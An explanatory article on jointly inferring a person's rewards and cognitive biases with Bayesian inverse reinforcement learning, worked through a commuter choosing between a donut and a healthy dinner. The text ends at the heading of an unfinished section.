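# Joint Bayesian inference of rewards and human biases from a library of candidate models

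## Background: inferring what people want from what they do

Joint Bayesian inference of rewards and biases estimates what a person values from their choices, without assuming that those choices serve the person's values well. The observer, usually a computer program, starts with a list of models of how people act on what they want. One model might describe a person who plans sensibly but makes random mistakes, and another might describe a person who gives in to nearby temptations. The observer then uses the person's recorded choices to work out which combinations of values and model are probable.

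Much of the interest in the problem comes from artificial intelligence. Reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, so somebody has to specify the reward. This is easy in chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but hard for most of what people want done. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, repeats the older example of a robot scrambling an egg, a task for which nobody knows what reward to specify. One way around this is to learn the reward from human behavior. Economists have long done something similar for other purposes, such as predicting how car buyers would respond to a tax rate that no government has yet tried.

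### Wants, plans and actions

Take a commuter who gets off the train hungry every evening. A donut shop stands at the station exit. A café that serves a healthier dinner is twenty minutes' walk away. (The example simplifies one that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, set on a small grid of streets with several restaurants.)

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It lists the states a person can be in (at the station exit, in the shop, in the café), the actions available in each state (buy a donut, walk on), the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. It usually also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, though the commuter's problem doesn't need one. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present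 state and action.

The reward function assigns a number to each situation according to how much the person values it, regardless of how well they pursue what they value. Suppose that a donut is worth 2 to the commuter and dinner at the café is worth 3, and assume for simplicity that the café is always open. If it were closed one evening in four, and the commuter then went hungry, walking on would be worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 on average.

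A policy gives the probability that the person takes each action in each situation. For example, the person might choose a donut on 62 evenings out of 100 and the walk on the other 38. The policy is what an observer can hope to learn by watching enough evenings.

The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) include all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases in the planner. If the commuter's reward is 2 for the donut and 3 for the café, a perfect planner chooses the café every evening. With the same rewards, a planner that halves the value of anything twenty minutes away chooses the donut, because it values the café at only 1.5.

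### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy. Control theorists had posed much the same problem in the 1960s. Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behavior is optimal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes.

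Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, a difficulty that was clear from the start. If a commuter goes to the café every evening, we can infer that they prefer the dinner to the donut, but not whether the dinner is worth 3 or 300. In longer problems, it can also be unclear which state is rewarding. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states explains the same behavior. Choosing a single reward function would hide this ambiguity, so they proposed assigning a probability to each possible one.

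The calculation needs a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before any behavior has come in. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with a given reward function would have acted as this person did. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each reward function in the light of the behavior:

P(reward | choices) = P(choices | reward) × P(reward) / P(choices)

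The prior can be uniform over some range, or it can encode knowledge about the task, for example that most states matter little and a few matter a lot. The likelihood requires a model of the person, because a reward function implies behavior only when combined with a planner.

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person is trying to maximize total reward and that the person's policy does not change over time. Because the policy is constant, each choice counts as separate evidence, and the observer can multiply the probabilities of the choices together. Both assumptions are open to doubt. For example, a commuter new to the town may take weeks to find out that the café is any good. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the assumption of near-optimal behavior a big limitation in such cases.

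For years, researchers could compute the posterior only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian method to two Atari games and to learning from raw pixels. It still uses Ramachandran and Amir's model of the person.

### The Boltzmann model

That model lets the person make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s, meaning the total reward the person can expect after taking a and then choosing as well as possible. The probability of the action is

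P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The precision parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 every action has the same probability and the behavior carries no information about the reward. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but β times the difference in value. A commuter with rewards of 2 and 3 chooses the café with probability 0.73 at β = 1, and with probability 0.99 at β = 5.

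Suppose the observer considers two reward functions with equal prior probability. In the first, the donut is worth 2 and the dinner 3. In the second, these values are swapped. At β = 1, the commuter chooses the donut with probability 0.27 under the first and 0.73 under the second, so after one donut choice the posterior probability that the commuter prefers donuts is 0.73. A second donut choice raises it to 0.88.

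Several fields arrived at this formula separately. Economists call it the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust point out that economists assume the person always chooses what is best at that moment, for reasons the observer sees only in part, whereas Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the randomness as error. Cognitive scientists use a similar construction, "inverse planning", as a theory of how people understand one another, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recounts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more principled argument for the formula, deriving it as the distribution that assumes least about a person who, on average, settles for an option within some margin of the best.

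The same model is now used in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and use it to train the language model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers usually hold β fixed, which amounts to treating every departure from a person's real preference as uniform noise.

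A practical reason for fixing β is that doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore concludes that β can be estimated only by using a task whose reward is already known.

### Why noise cannot stand in for bias

People's mistakes are often systematic. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. Suppose an observer uses the Boltzmann model to treat each day as a choice between smoking and not smoking. For any β, the model gives the more valued option a probability of at least one half, so under this model a person who smokes on most days must value smoking more than not smoking. The observer will predict the person's smoking quite well but will be wrong about what the person wants.

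More data makes the problem worse. Suppose the commuter truly values the dinner at 3 and the donut at 2, but halves the value of anything twenty minutes away, which lowers the dinner to 1.5. With β = 1, the commuter then chooses the donut on about 62 evenings in 100. The observer, who doesn't know about the halving, again compares the two reward functions above. Each donut multiplies the odds in favor of the donut-preferring function by e (about 2.72), and each dinner divides them by e. After 100 evenings, with 62 donuts and 38 dinners, the odds are e to the power 24, or about 26 billion to one, in favor of the donut-preferring function, even though the commuter prefers the dinner.

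Assuming a noisier person would make the observer far less confident, but still wrong. With β = 0.1, the same 100 evenings give odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of the donut-preferring reward function. Every positive β favors that function as long as the commuter picks the donut more often than not.

The loss of confidence is still useful. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, first estimated β from tasks with a known reward and then used it to infer unknown ones. This improved the inference even when the people, simulated or real, had systematic biases. They also proved that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so it is safer to guess β too low than too high. A well-chosen β should help most when people still tend to choose what they value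 despite their biases, unlike the smoker and the commuter, whose biases make them tend to choose against it.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of known biases and inferred their reward functions from their behavior. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. The people were simulated because nobody has a real person's true reward function to check the estimate against, which is a problem throughout the field.

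### From one model to a library

One response is to pick a specific bias and build it into the planner. If the commuter really does halve the value of distant things, an observer who assumes this will infer the right preference. But the observer may pick the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an observer who assumed the student overvalued immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

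Another response is to assume no particular bias and learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to act as the planner. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but they lost more accuracy by replacing an exact planning calculation with an approximate network than they gained from the flexibility. Better networks would presumably reduce that loss, but assumptions would still be needed, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner can be any rule at all, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

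Joint inference over a candidate library falls between these two. The library is a finite list of bias types, such as noisy rationality, overvaluing the present, and holding false beliefs. Each type is a family of planners with its own parameters. The observer assigns a prior probability to each bias type and each reward function, then computes the joint posterior, which is the probability of each combination of reward, bias type and bias parameters given the observed behavior. Evans and colleagues did this for people who might be ignorant of the facts, inconsistent over time, or both.

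With several models, comparing bias types requires the denominator of Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir never had to compute it, since it is the same for every reward function under a single model. Computed separately for each bias type, it is that type's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under that type, averaged over its prior on rewards and parameters. For one donut, with the two reward functions equally probable, the marginal likelihood is 0.50 for the Boltzmann model and 0.75 for the model that halves distant rewards. If the two bias types were equally probable beforehand, the second is now 1.5 times as probable as the first.

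The observer can then use Bayesian model averaging instead of choosing a single bias type. This method takes the conclusion that each type would support on its own, here about whether the commuter prefers the dinner, and combines these conclusions, weighting each by its type's posterior probability. The weights depend on the data and on a prior that someone has to supply. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal version, the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability, and is undefined without those weights.

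## The candidate models of human bias

A bias type can enter the library only if it specifies, for every reward function, how probable each action is. "People give in to temptation" is too vague for that. Chan and colleagues get precise versions of many biases by starting with a perfect planner and changing one part of its calculation at a time. The perfect planner finds the value V(s) of each situation from the Bellman equation:

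V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the possible next situations s′, discounted by γ. A biased person might use the wrong γ, the wrong probabilities P or a distorted version of the reward R. In the library of Evans and colleagues, the Boltzmann formula then converts the biased values into choice probabilities, so every type also has a precision parameter β.

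### Myopia

The simplest candidate is a person who gives later rewards too little weight. One way to model this is to lower γ. With time steps of twenty minutes, γ = 0.5 reproduces the commuter who halves the value of the dinner and, at β = 1, buys the donut on 62 evenings in 100. Another way is to give the person a short horizon, so that they count rewards in full for h steps and ignore later ones. With h = 1, only immediate rewards count, so the dinner is worth nothing at the station exit and the commuter buys the donut on 88 evenings in 100. With h = 2, the dinner counts in full and the figure drops to 27.

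The two versions differ when options lie at several distances. A café forty minutes away keeps a quarter of its value under γ = 0.5, but all or none of it under a short horizon.

A myopic person typically takes a small immediate gain even when nothing good follows from it. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver takes the same path whether they like high or low speeds, but a myopic driver who likes high speeds starts to pass on the right to make more progress.

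### Hyperbolic discounting

A low discount factor cannot explain why people change their minds. Many people leave the office intending to eat a healthy dinner and then buy a donut, but a commuter with γ = 0.5 who prefers the donut at the shop door would also have preferred it an hour earlier.

Hyperbolic discounting allows for this. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the parameter k ≥ 0 sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1, and delay again measured in steps of twenty minutes, the dinner is worth 1.5 at the shop door, as before. Forty minutes earlier, the donut is two steps away and worth 2/3 ≈ 0.67, while the dinner is three steps away and worth 3/4 = 0.75. So the commuter prefers the dinner in advance and the donut on arrival. Evans and colleagues give the standard example with money: a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100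 in 30.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate an old result that exponential discounting (with weights γ, γ², γ³, ...) is the only kind that never produces such preference reversals. With any other kind, a person whose preferences will change must plan using some assumption about their own later choices, and the discount formula doesn't supply one.

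A naive person assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now. A sophisticated person predicts their future choices correctly. Evans and colleagues produce both from a single recursion, in which d is how far ahead the person is looking and ∝ means "proportional to":

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + expected value of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here a′ is the action the person expects to take in the next situation s′. The naive person draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which reflects how they value the later options now. The sophisticated person uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which reflects how they will value those options when they reach s′. The observer sets d to 0 to find what either person actually does.

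An example from Skalse and Abate illustrates the recursion. Buying a gym membership has reward −1, exercising one step later has −16, enjoying the benefits one step after that has 30, and going home has 0. With k = 1 and no noise, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 at the start. The naive person therefore expects to exercise, values the membership at −1 + 2 = 1, and buys it. At the gym, the same two steps are worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the naive person goes home. The sophisticated person predicts this, values the membership at −1, and never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same k, and they would all behave alike under exponential discounting.

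### Two walks to dinner

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on their restaurant grid, which has two branches of a donut chain, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the café, which passes the second donut branch, but when she gets near the branch she goes in. This is a poor route whatever she likes best. If she wanted a donut, the first branch was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. If the two branches are equally good, her walk is a large mistake under the Boltzmann model. We would expect it from a naive hyperbolic discounter, because the café looks better from a distance and the donut looks better close up.

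Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that she would turn off at the second branch, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids it. Without a longer route, she might go straight to the first donut branch, since she'd end up with a donut anyway. If she valued the café highly enough, she would instead walk past the second branch, correctly predicting that she could resist.

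Evans and colleagues make some food especially tempting by giving each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. A donut can then be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards, and discounting leads the agent to overlook the regret only when the donut is near.

Adding a second train line puts the commuter in Beth's position. The second line has no donut shop at its station, but reaches the café five minutes later than the usual line. The commuter picks a line forty minutes before the usual train would reach the donut shop. At that point dinner by the usual line is worth 0.75, dinner by the second line is worth 3/4.25 ≈ 0.71, and a donut is worth 0.67. A naive commuter takes the usual line to get dinner sooner, but ends up buying a donut. A sophisticated commuter predicts this and takes the second line. An observer who didn't consider that the commuter might be sophisticated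 might conclude that the commuter simply likes the second line.

### Temptation as a second reward function

Preference reversals can also arise without a hyperbolic discount curve. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person with two reward functions, one for fast, automatic reactions and one for slower deliberation. The person chooses according to the deliberate rewards minus a control cost, which is a parameter ψ times the automatic reward forgone.

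In Peysakhovich's example, a person chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The automatic rewards are 1 for the donut and 0 for the smoothie, and the deliberate rewards are −1 and 1. The donut has a net value of −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person drinks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. If the person chooses today what to have tomorrow, and the automatic system discounts the future more heavily, the threshold rises to 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₂ is the deliberate discount factor and γ₁ the automatic one. If ψ is between the two thresholds, the person eats the donut today but commits to the smoothie for tomorrow.

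Unlike hyperbolic discounting, the two-system model provides a fixed standard for judging choices, the deliberate rewards. When a hyperbolic discounter's earlier and later selves disagree about whether a choice was good, someone has to decide which self counts. But using the deliberate rewards as the standard assumes that they are what the person really values, and a person who places a high value on eating donuts may disagree.

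### False beliefs

A person can also plan well on wrong information. The observer represents the person's belief as a probability p(s) for each possible state of the world. When the person sees something, o, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The person then chooses by expected value under their belief, whether or not that belief is correct. The parameters are the probabilities in the initial belief. Suppose the café is always open but the commuter thinks it is open on only half of all evenings. Walking on then seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the commuter usually buys the donut. One evening, the commuter passes people carrying the café's bags, and thinks such people appear on 80% of evenings when the café is open and 20% of evenings when it is closed. The commuter's belief that the café is open rises to 0.8, walking on seems to be worth 2.4, and the commuter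 becomes more likely to choose dinner than the donut.

This sensitivity to information is typical of the type, as are trips to places that turn out to be shut. Such a trip could also explain Beth's detour. If the noodle shop is closed and she doesn't know it, she may have been heading there.

A person can also be wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on chance events, by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If the café is really open three evenings in four, a commuter with n = 2 treats that probability as 0.9 and values the walk at 2.7 instead of 2.25. As n grows, the commuter comes closer to treating the most likely outcome as certain.

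For optimism and pessimism, Chan and colleagues multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale, with ω positive for optimists and negative for pessimists. At ω = −0.5, the commuter acts as if the café were open on only 40% of evenings. The distortion depends on the reward function, because a pessimist who values the dinner more thinks it less likely. An observer therefore can't work out the pessimist's probabilities before inferring the rewards. These models treat ω and n as fixed traits, so they stay the same however many successful dinners the commuter has.

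### Attitudes to risk

With the café closed one evening in four, a commuter with accurate beliefs might still take the donut, out of dislike for the chance of going hungry. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extending earlier work by Majumdar and others, model this with coherent risk measures. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and the expected cost is one example. A coherent one satisfies four conditions:

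- A cost that is never higher than another, whatever happens, counts as no riskier.
- Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling the cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so that spreading one's bets never looks worse.

The best-known example is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, so the commuter values the walk at 2.25 and prefers it to the donut. At α = 0.5 only the worse half of evenings counts. The café is closed on half of these, so the walk is worth 1.5 and the commuter chooses the donut. At α = 0.25 the café is closed on every evening that counts, so the walk is worth 0.

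The commuter would get the same 1.5 by doubling the probability that the café is closed. More generally, every coherent risk measure is the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. A person is neutral to risk if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution.

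The candidate models also cover aversion to unknown odds, which no adjustment of the rewards can explain. In Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether the $10 prize is for red or for black. If they were assigning fixed probabilities to the second urn, they would have to think it held fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, which is impossible because it holds 100 in total.

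Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With a minute of training data per person, they could reproduce driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. Their model also matched the participants' driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a collision was possible.

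Coherent measures with an averaged bad tail describe caution. They don't describe a person who buys both insurance and lottery tickets, which is the behavior typical of probability weighting. A common one-parameter form replaces the probability p of one of two outcomes by

w(p) = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

When n is below 1, small probabilities gain weight. At n = 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 9%, and the one-in-four chance of a closed café counts as 37%. This lowers the value of the walk to about 1.9 and makes the commuter favour the donut. For two outcomes, the illusion of control uses the same formula with n above 1. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes the curve to how people mentally represent probabilities.

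In prospect theory, which made probability weighting well known, people also feel losses more strongly than gains. Chan and colleagues model this loss aversion by replacing a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c × log(1 + r), where c sets the strength of the aversion. Suppose the dinner's 3 is made up of 4 for the food and −1 for the walk. With c = 2, the dinner comes to about 0.22, against 1.10 for the donut. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines both traditions by putting a value function from prospect theory inside a learner with a coherent risk measure.

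### Types that contain other types

Most of these types include the Boltzmann model as a special case. Setting k = 0 in the recursion removes the discounting, so naive and sophisticated people no longer differ.

| Bias type | Parameter | Value that gives back the Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | γ | the task's own discount factor |
| Short horizon | h | at least the length of the task |
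| Hyperbolic, naive or sophisticated | k | 0 |
| False belief | p(s) | the true probabilities |
| Illusion of control, probability weighting | n | 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | ω | 0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | α | 1 |
| Loss aversion in the logarithmic form | c | none |

The last row is an exception because the logarithm still compresses large rewards when c = 1. Evidence for this type may therefore come from the compression alone, even if the person is not loss averse.

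Biases can also occur together. Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by an initial belief, a reward function, a label for whether the person discounts and in which form, the discount parameter k, and the noise parameter. The recursion runs over beliefs as well as situations, and the expected reward at each step is discounted and weighted by the person's beliefs. A commuter with k = 1 who wrongly thinks that the café is closed one evening in four values the walk at 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13, and at β = 1 buys the donut on about 71 evenings in 100, which is more often than with either bias alone.

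### Candidates from 2025 and 2026

The newer candidates mostly add something hidden that changes from one choice to the next, such as a memory or a depth of planning. The probability of an action becomes an average:

P(action | history) = Σ P(hidden state | history) × P(action | hidden state)

where the sum runs over everything the hidden state could be.

Limited memory is one such addition. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) uses what the person remembers of earlier observations and actions as the hidden state. A function with a parameter θ, specific to each person, corrupts this memory over time. The person then forms a belief from the corrupted memory by Bayes' rule and acts sensibly on it. A typical result is looking for a lost phone in places where it can't be. Unlike the false beliefs above, beliefs formed this way can get worse without misleading evidence, because old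 memories keep changing.

Suppose the commuter read a notice on Monday that the café would be open on Thursday. There is a 60% chance that the commuter still remembers this on Thursday. If so, the walk is worth 3 and the probability of a donut is 0.27 (at β = 1). If not, the commuter thinks the café is as likely to be closed as open, and the probability is 0.62. The observer can't see whether the commuter remembers, and has to use the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.62 ≈ 0.41.

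The number of possible memories grows very quickly with the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore track a sample of simulated memories for each candidate θ, and give more weight to the ones that predicted what the person did. In simulations of a maze where the person has to remember an object seen earlier, this method recovered θ from fewer than 100 steps. They inferred only memory and belief, in a task whose goal was known. Joint inference would also have to account for uncertainty about the reward.

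Planning depth can vary too. Jacob (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treats the amount of computation a person puts into a choice as hidden, and this matched or beat Boltzmann models in three tasks, including predicting chess moves. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the depth change with the situation, since people under time pressure, for instance, plan less far ahead. Their likelihood is

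P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

where h is the number of steps over which the person adds up rewards explicitly. A rough estimate stands in for everything beyond h, so the cutoff is softer than in the short-horizon model above. One reward function serves every depth. If the commuter looks one step ahead on half of all rainy evenings, with no such estimate, and far enough to count the dinner on the rest, the probability of a donut in the rain is (0.88 + 0.27)/2 ≈ 0.57.

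Kim and colleagues tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The gain is considerable, but it is only in predicting actions, and they fit a single reward function instead of computing a posterior.

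Other people don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with an estimate of their own reward function in place of the real one:

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(β × R̂ₜ(a))

The estimate R̂ₜ approaches the true reward R over time, fast enough that the average error goes to zero. If our commuter is new in town and guesses that the dinner is worth 1, the probability of a donut is 0.73 at first and falls to 0.27 as the guess approaches 3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from the long-run frequencies of the choices, because the effect of early mistakes on those frequencies shrinks to zero. They also consider a weaker assumption, that the person's average loss from imperfect choices goes to zero. In that case the observer can learn which action is best, but not by how much.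 Neither assumption is a complete likelihood, so adding this candidate to a library would still require specifying how the person learns.

Learning can also fail permanently. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models confirmation bias as a filter between what happens and what the person perceives. When an outcome falls short of expectations, the person perceives something closer to what they expected. If the commuter expects a dinner worth 3 but gets one worth 1, and the filter closes half the gap, the commuter perceives it as worth 2. The person updates correctly on these perceptions and chooses accordingly. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has a positive probability of staying with an inferior option forever. To compute the likelihood, the observer averages over all the beliefs the person could currently hold, given their choices so far.

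Horter and colleagues make a more modest change for people who rate language models' answers. They let β depend on the context and on the response the person is judging. Because this adds no hidden state, it takes much less computation than tracking a memory or a belief.

### Choosing what goes in

No list of candidate models will cover every human bias. The essay *What are biases anyway* points out that the word "bias" covers very different kinds of mathematical objects, and that none of its toy models seems universal. The types above show this variety, since they alter discount weights, probabilities, rewards and memories. Changing the Bellman equation part by part is at least systematic, and it turns up candidates that might otherwise be missed. For instance, Chan and colleagues replace the sum of rewards over time with something close to their maximum, which describes a person who judges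 an experience by its best moment and neglects how long it lasted. They also note that real people have a mix of biases, some still undiscovered.

A library should probably favor a variety of bias types over precise parameter values. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong parameter still did better than one who assumed only noise. So a few coarse values of k, plus a false-belief type, may well be a better use of computing time than a fine grid for k alone.

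Computing time is a constraint, because the observer must solve a planning problem for every combination of reward function, type and parameters. With 20 possible values each for the donut and the dinner, there are 400 reward functions. Combining these with ten values of k in two forms, naive and sophisticated, gives 8,000 planning problems, and including ten possible beliefs about the café gives 80,000. Each problem is also larger than an ordinary planning problem, because the recursion needs values for every delay as well as every situation.

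There are shortcuts, but they can change the model. Chan and colleagues use a version of hyperbolic discounting that fits into a single Bellman equation, replacing the bracket with (R + V)/(1 + kV). A single reward r at delay d is then worth r/(1 + krd), so larger rewards are discounted more steeply. With k = 1, the dinner is worth 0.75 at the station exit, compared with 1.5 under the formula of Evans and colleagues. Two libraries that both list "hyperbolic discounting" may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same commuter.

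Overlap is harder to avoid. At the shop door, a discount factor of 0.5, a hyperbolic k of 1 and a belief that the café is open half the time all give the dinner a value of 1.5 and predict 62 donuts in 100 evenings. Overlap can also extend beyond particular parameter values. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that perfectly patient people who can only forecast the future noisily will act as if they discounted it, because they sensibly adjust each forecast towards an average. Peysakhovich likewise notes that two-system models can produce discounting that looks very similar to hyperbolic discounting.

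This matters only when the types differ on something the observer needs to know. All three explanations of the 62 donuts imply that the commuter prefers the dinner, so an observer who only wants to know the reward doesn't need to choose between them. An observer who wants to help does, because telling the commuter that the café is always open would work only if the trouble is a false belief. Near-duplicates also affect the prior. If the library consists of the Boltzmann model and these three types, each with equal probability, then three quarters of the prior goes to types that can undervalue the dinner. One remedy is to divide a single share of the prior among the near-duplicates.

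## Computing the joint posterior over rewards and bias types

To compute a joint posterior, the observer first writes down everything about the person that could affect their choices. Evans and colleagues put the five items from the previous section into one tuple,

θ = (p, R, Y, k, β),

where p is the initial belief, R the reward function, Y the bias type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k the discount strength and β the precision. (They write U for the reward function and α for the precision.) False beliefs don't need a label of their own, because p already covers them. A library with other bias types would need their parameters in the tuple as well.

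Each θ is a complete hypothesis about what the person wants and how they act on it, so it gives a probability for every action in every situation. Bayes' rule then has the same form as before, with θ in place of the reward function:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues use independent uniform distributions over bounded intervals for the prior P(θ). So before seeing any choices, an observer who found out that someone discounts steeply would learn nothing about whether they like donuts. The parameters usually become dependent once the observer has seen some choices.

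The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a hypothesis θ.
2. Solve the planning problem of a person described by θ, which gives that person's policy.
3. Multiply together the probabilities that this policy gives to the observed actions, and multiply the result by the prior probability of θ. This is the score of θ.
4. Repeat for every other hypothesis, then divide each score by the sum of all the scores.
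5. To find the probability of a reward function, add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it, whatever their type and parameters.

Step 5 carries the observer's uncertainty about the biases into the conclusion about the reward. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply the same approach to language models instead of people. They use a model's choices in three games about shared resources to estimate how much weight it gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. A model that contributes little to a common pot may give little weight to its partner's payoff, but it may also be planning only one round ahead or discounting later rounds. Assuming one of these explanations in advance could make the estimated preferences look more certain than they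 are.

### Ten evenings at the station

Setting the donut's reward to 1 simplifies the commuter's numbers. Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so rewards of 2 and 3 with β = 1 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1.5 with β = 2. From here on, the donut gives a reward of 1 immediately, the healthy dinner gives a reward of v one step later, and β = 2.

Suppose the observer considers two values of v, 0.5 and 1.5, and two bias types. The rational type doesn't discount, though it still makes random errors. The biased type discounts hyperbolically with k = 2 (steeper than the k = 1 used earlier), so it divides the value of the dinner by 3. The commuter makes only one decision each evening, at the shop door, so it doesn't matter whether the biased type is naive or sophisticated. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 1/4.

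Now suppose the commuter buys a donut on 7 evenings out of 10. Take the hypothesis that the commuter is biased and that v = 1.5. At the shop door the dinner seems to be worth 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the donut. Multiplying by β gives 1, so the probability of a donut is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731. The probability of the ten choices, in the order in which they occurred, is 0.731⁷ × 0.269³ ≈ 0.00217. The other three hypotheses work the same way:

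| Type | v | Probability of a donut | Probability of the ten choices | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.00217 | 0.389 |
| Rational | 1.5 | 0.269 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.00119 | 0.214 |
| Biased | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.00217 | 0.389 |

The commuter values the donut more than the dinner if v = 0.5, so adding the two rows with that value gives the probability of this preference, about 0.60. An observer who considered only the rational type would divide 0.00217 by the sum of the first two rows and get 0.98. Allowing one more explanation for the same choices therefore lowers the probability from 0.98 to about 0.60.

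The posterior also captures the link between type and reward, which separate estimates of the two would miss. The commuter almost certainly prefers the donut if they are rational, but the probability is only 0.35 if they are biased. Evans and colleagues find a similar link for Beth, whose detour makes most sense when the value of the café and the strength of her discounting are in balance.

If the commuter tends to repeat the previous evening's choice out of habit, we learn less from ten evenings than this calculation suggests. Abels and colleagues allow for habit by adding one more parameter, b, inside the exponential of the Boltzmann formula for whichever action the player took last. The observer can still multiply the probabilities of the choices, because each one now takes the previous choice into account.

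### How marginal likelihoods become type weights

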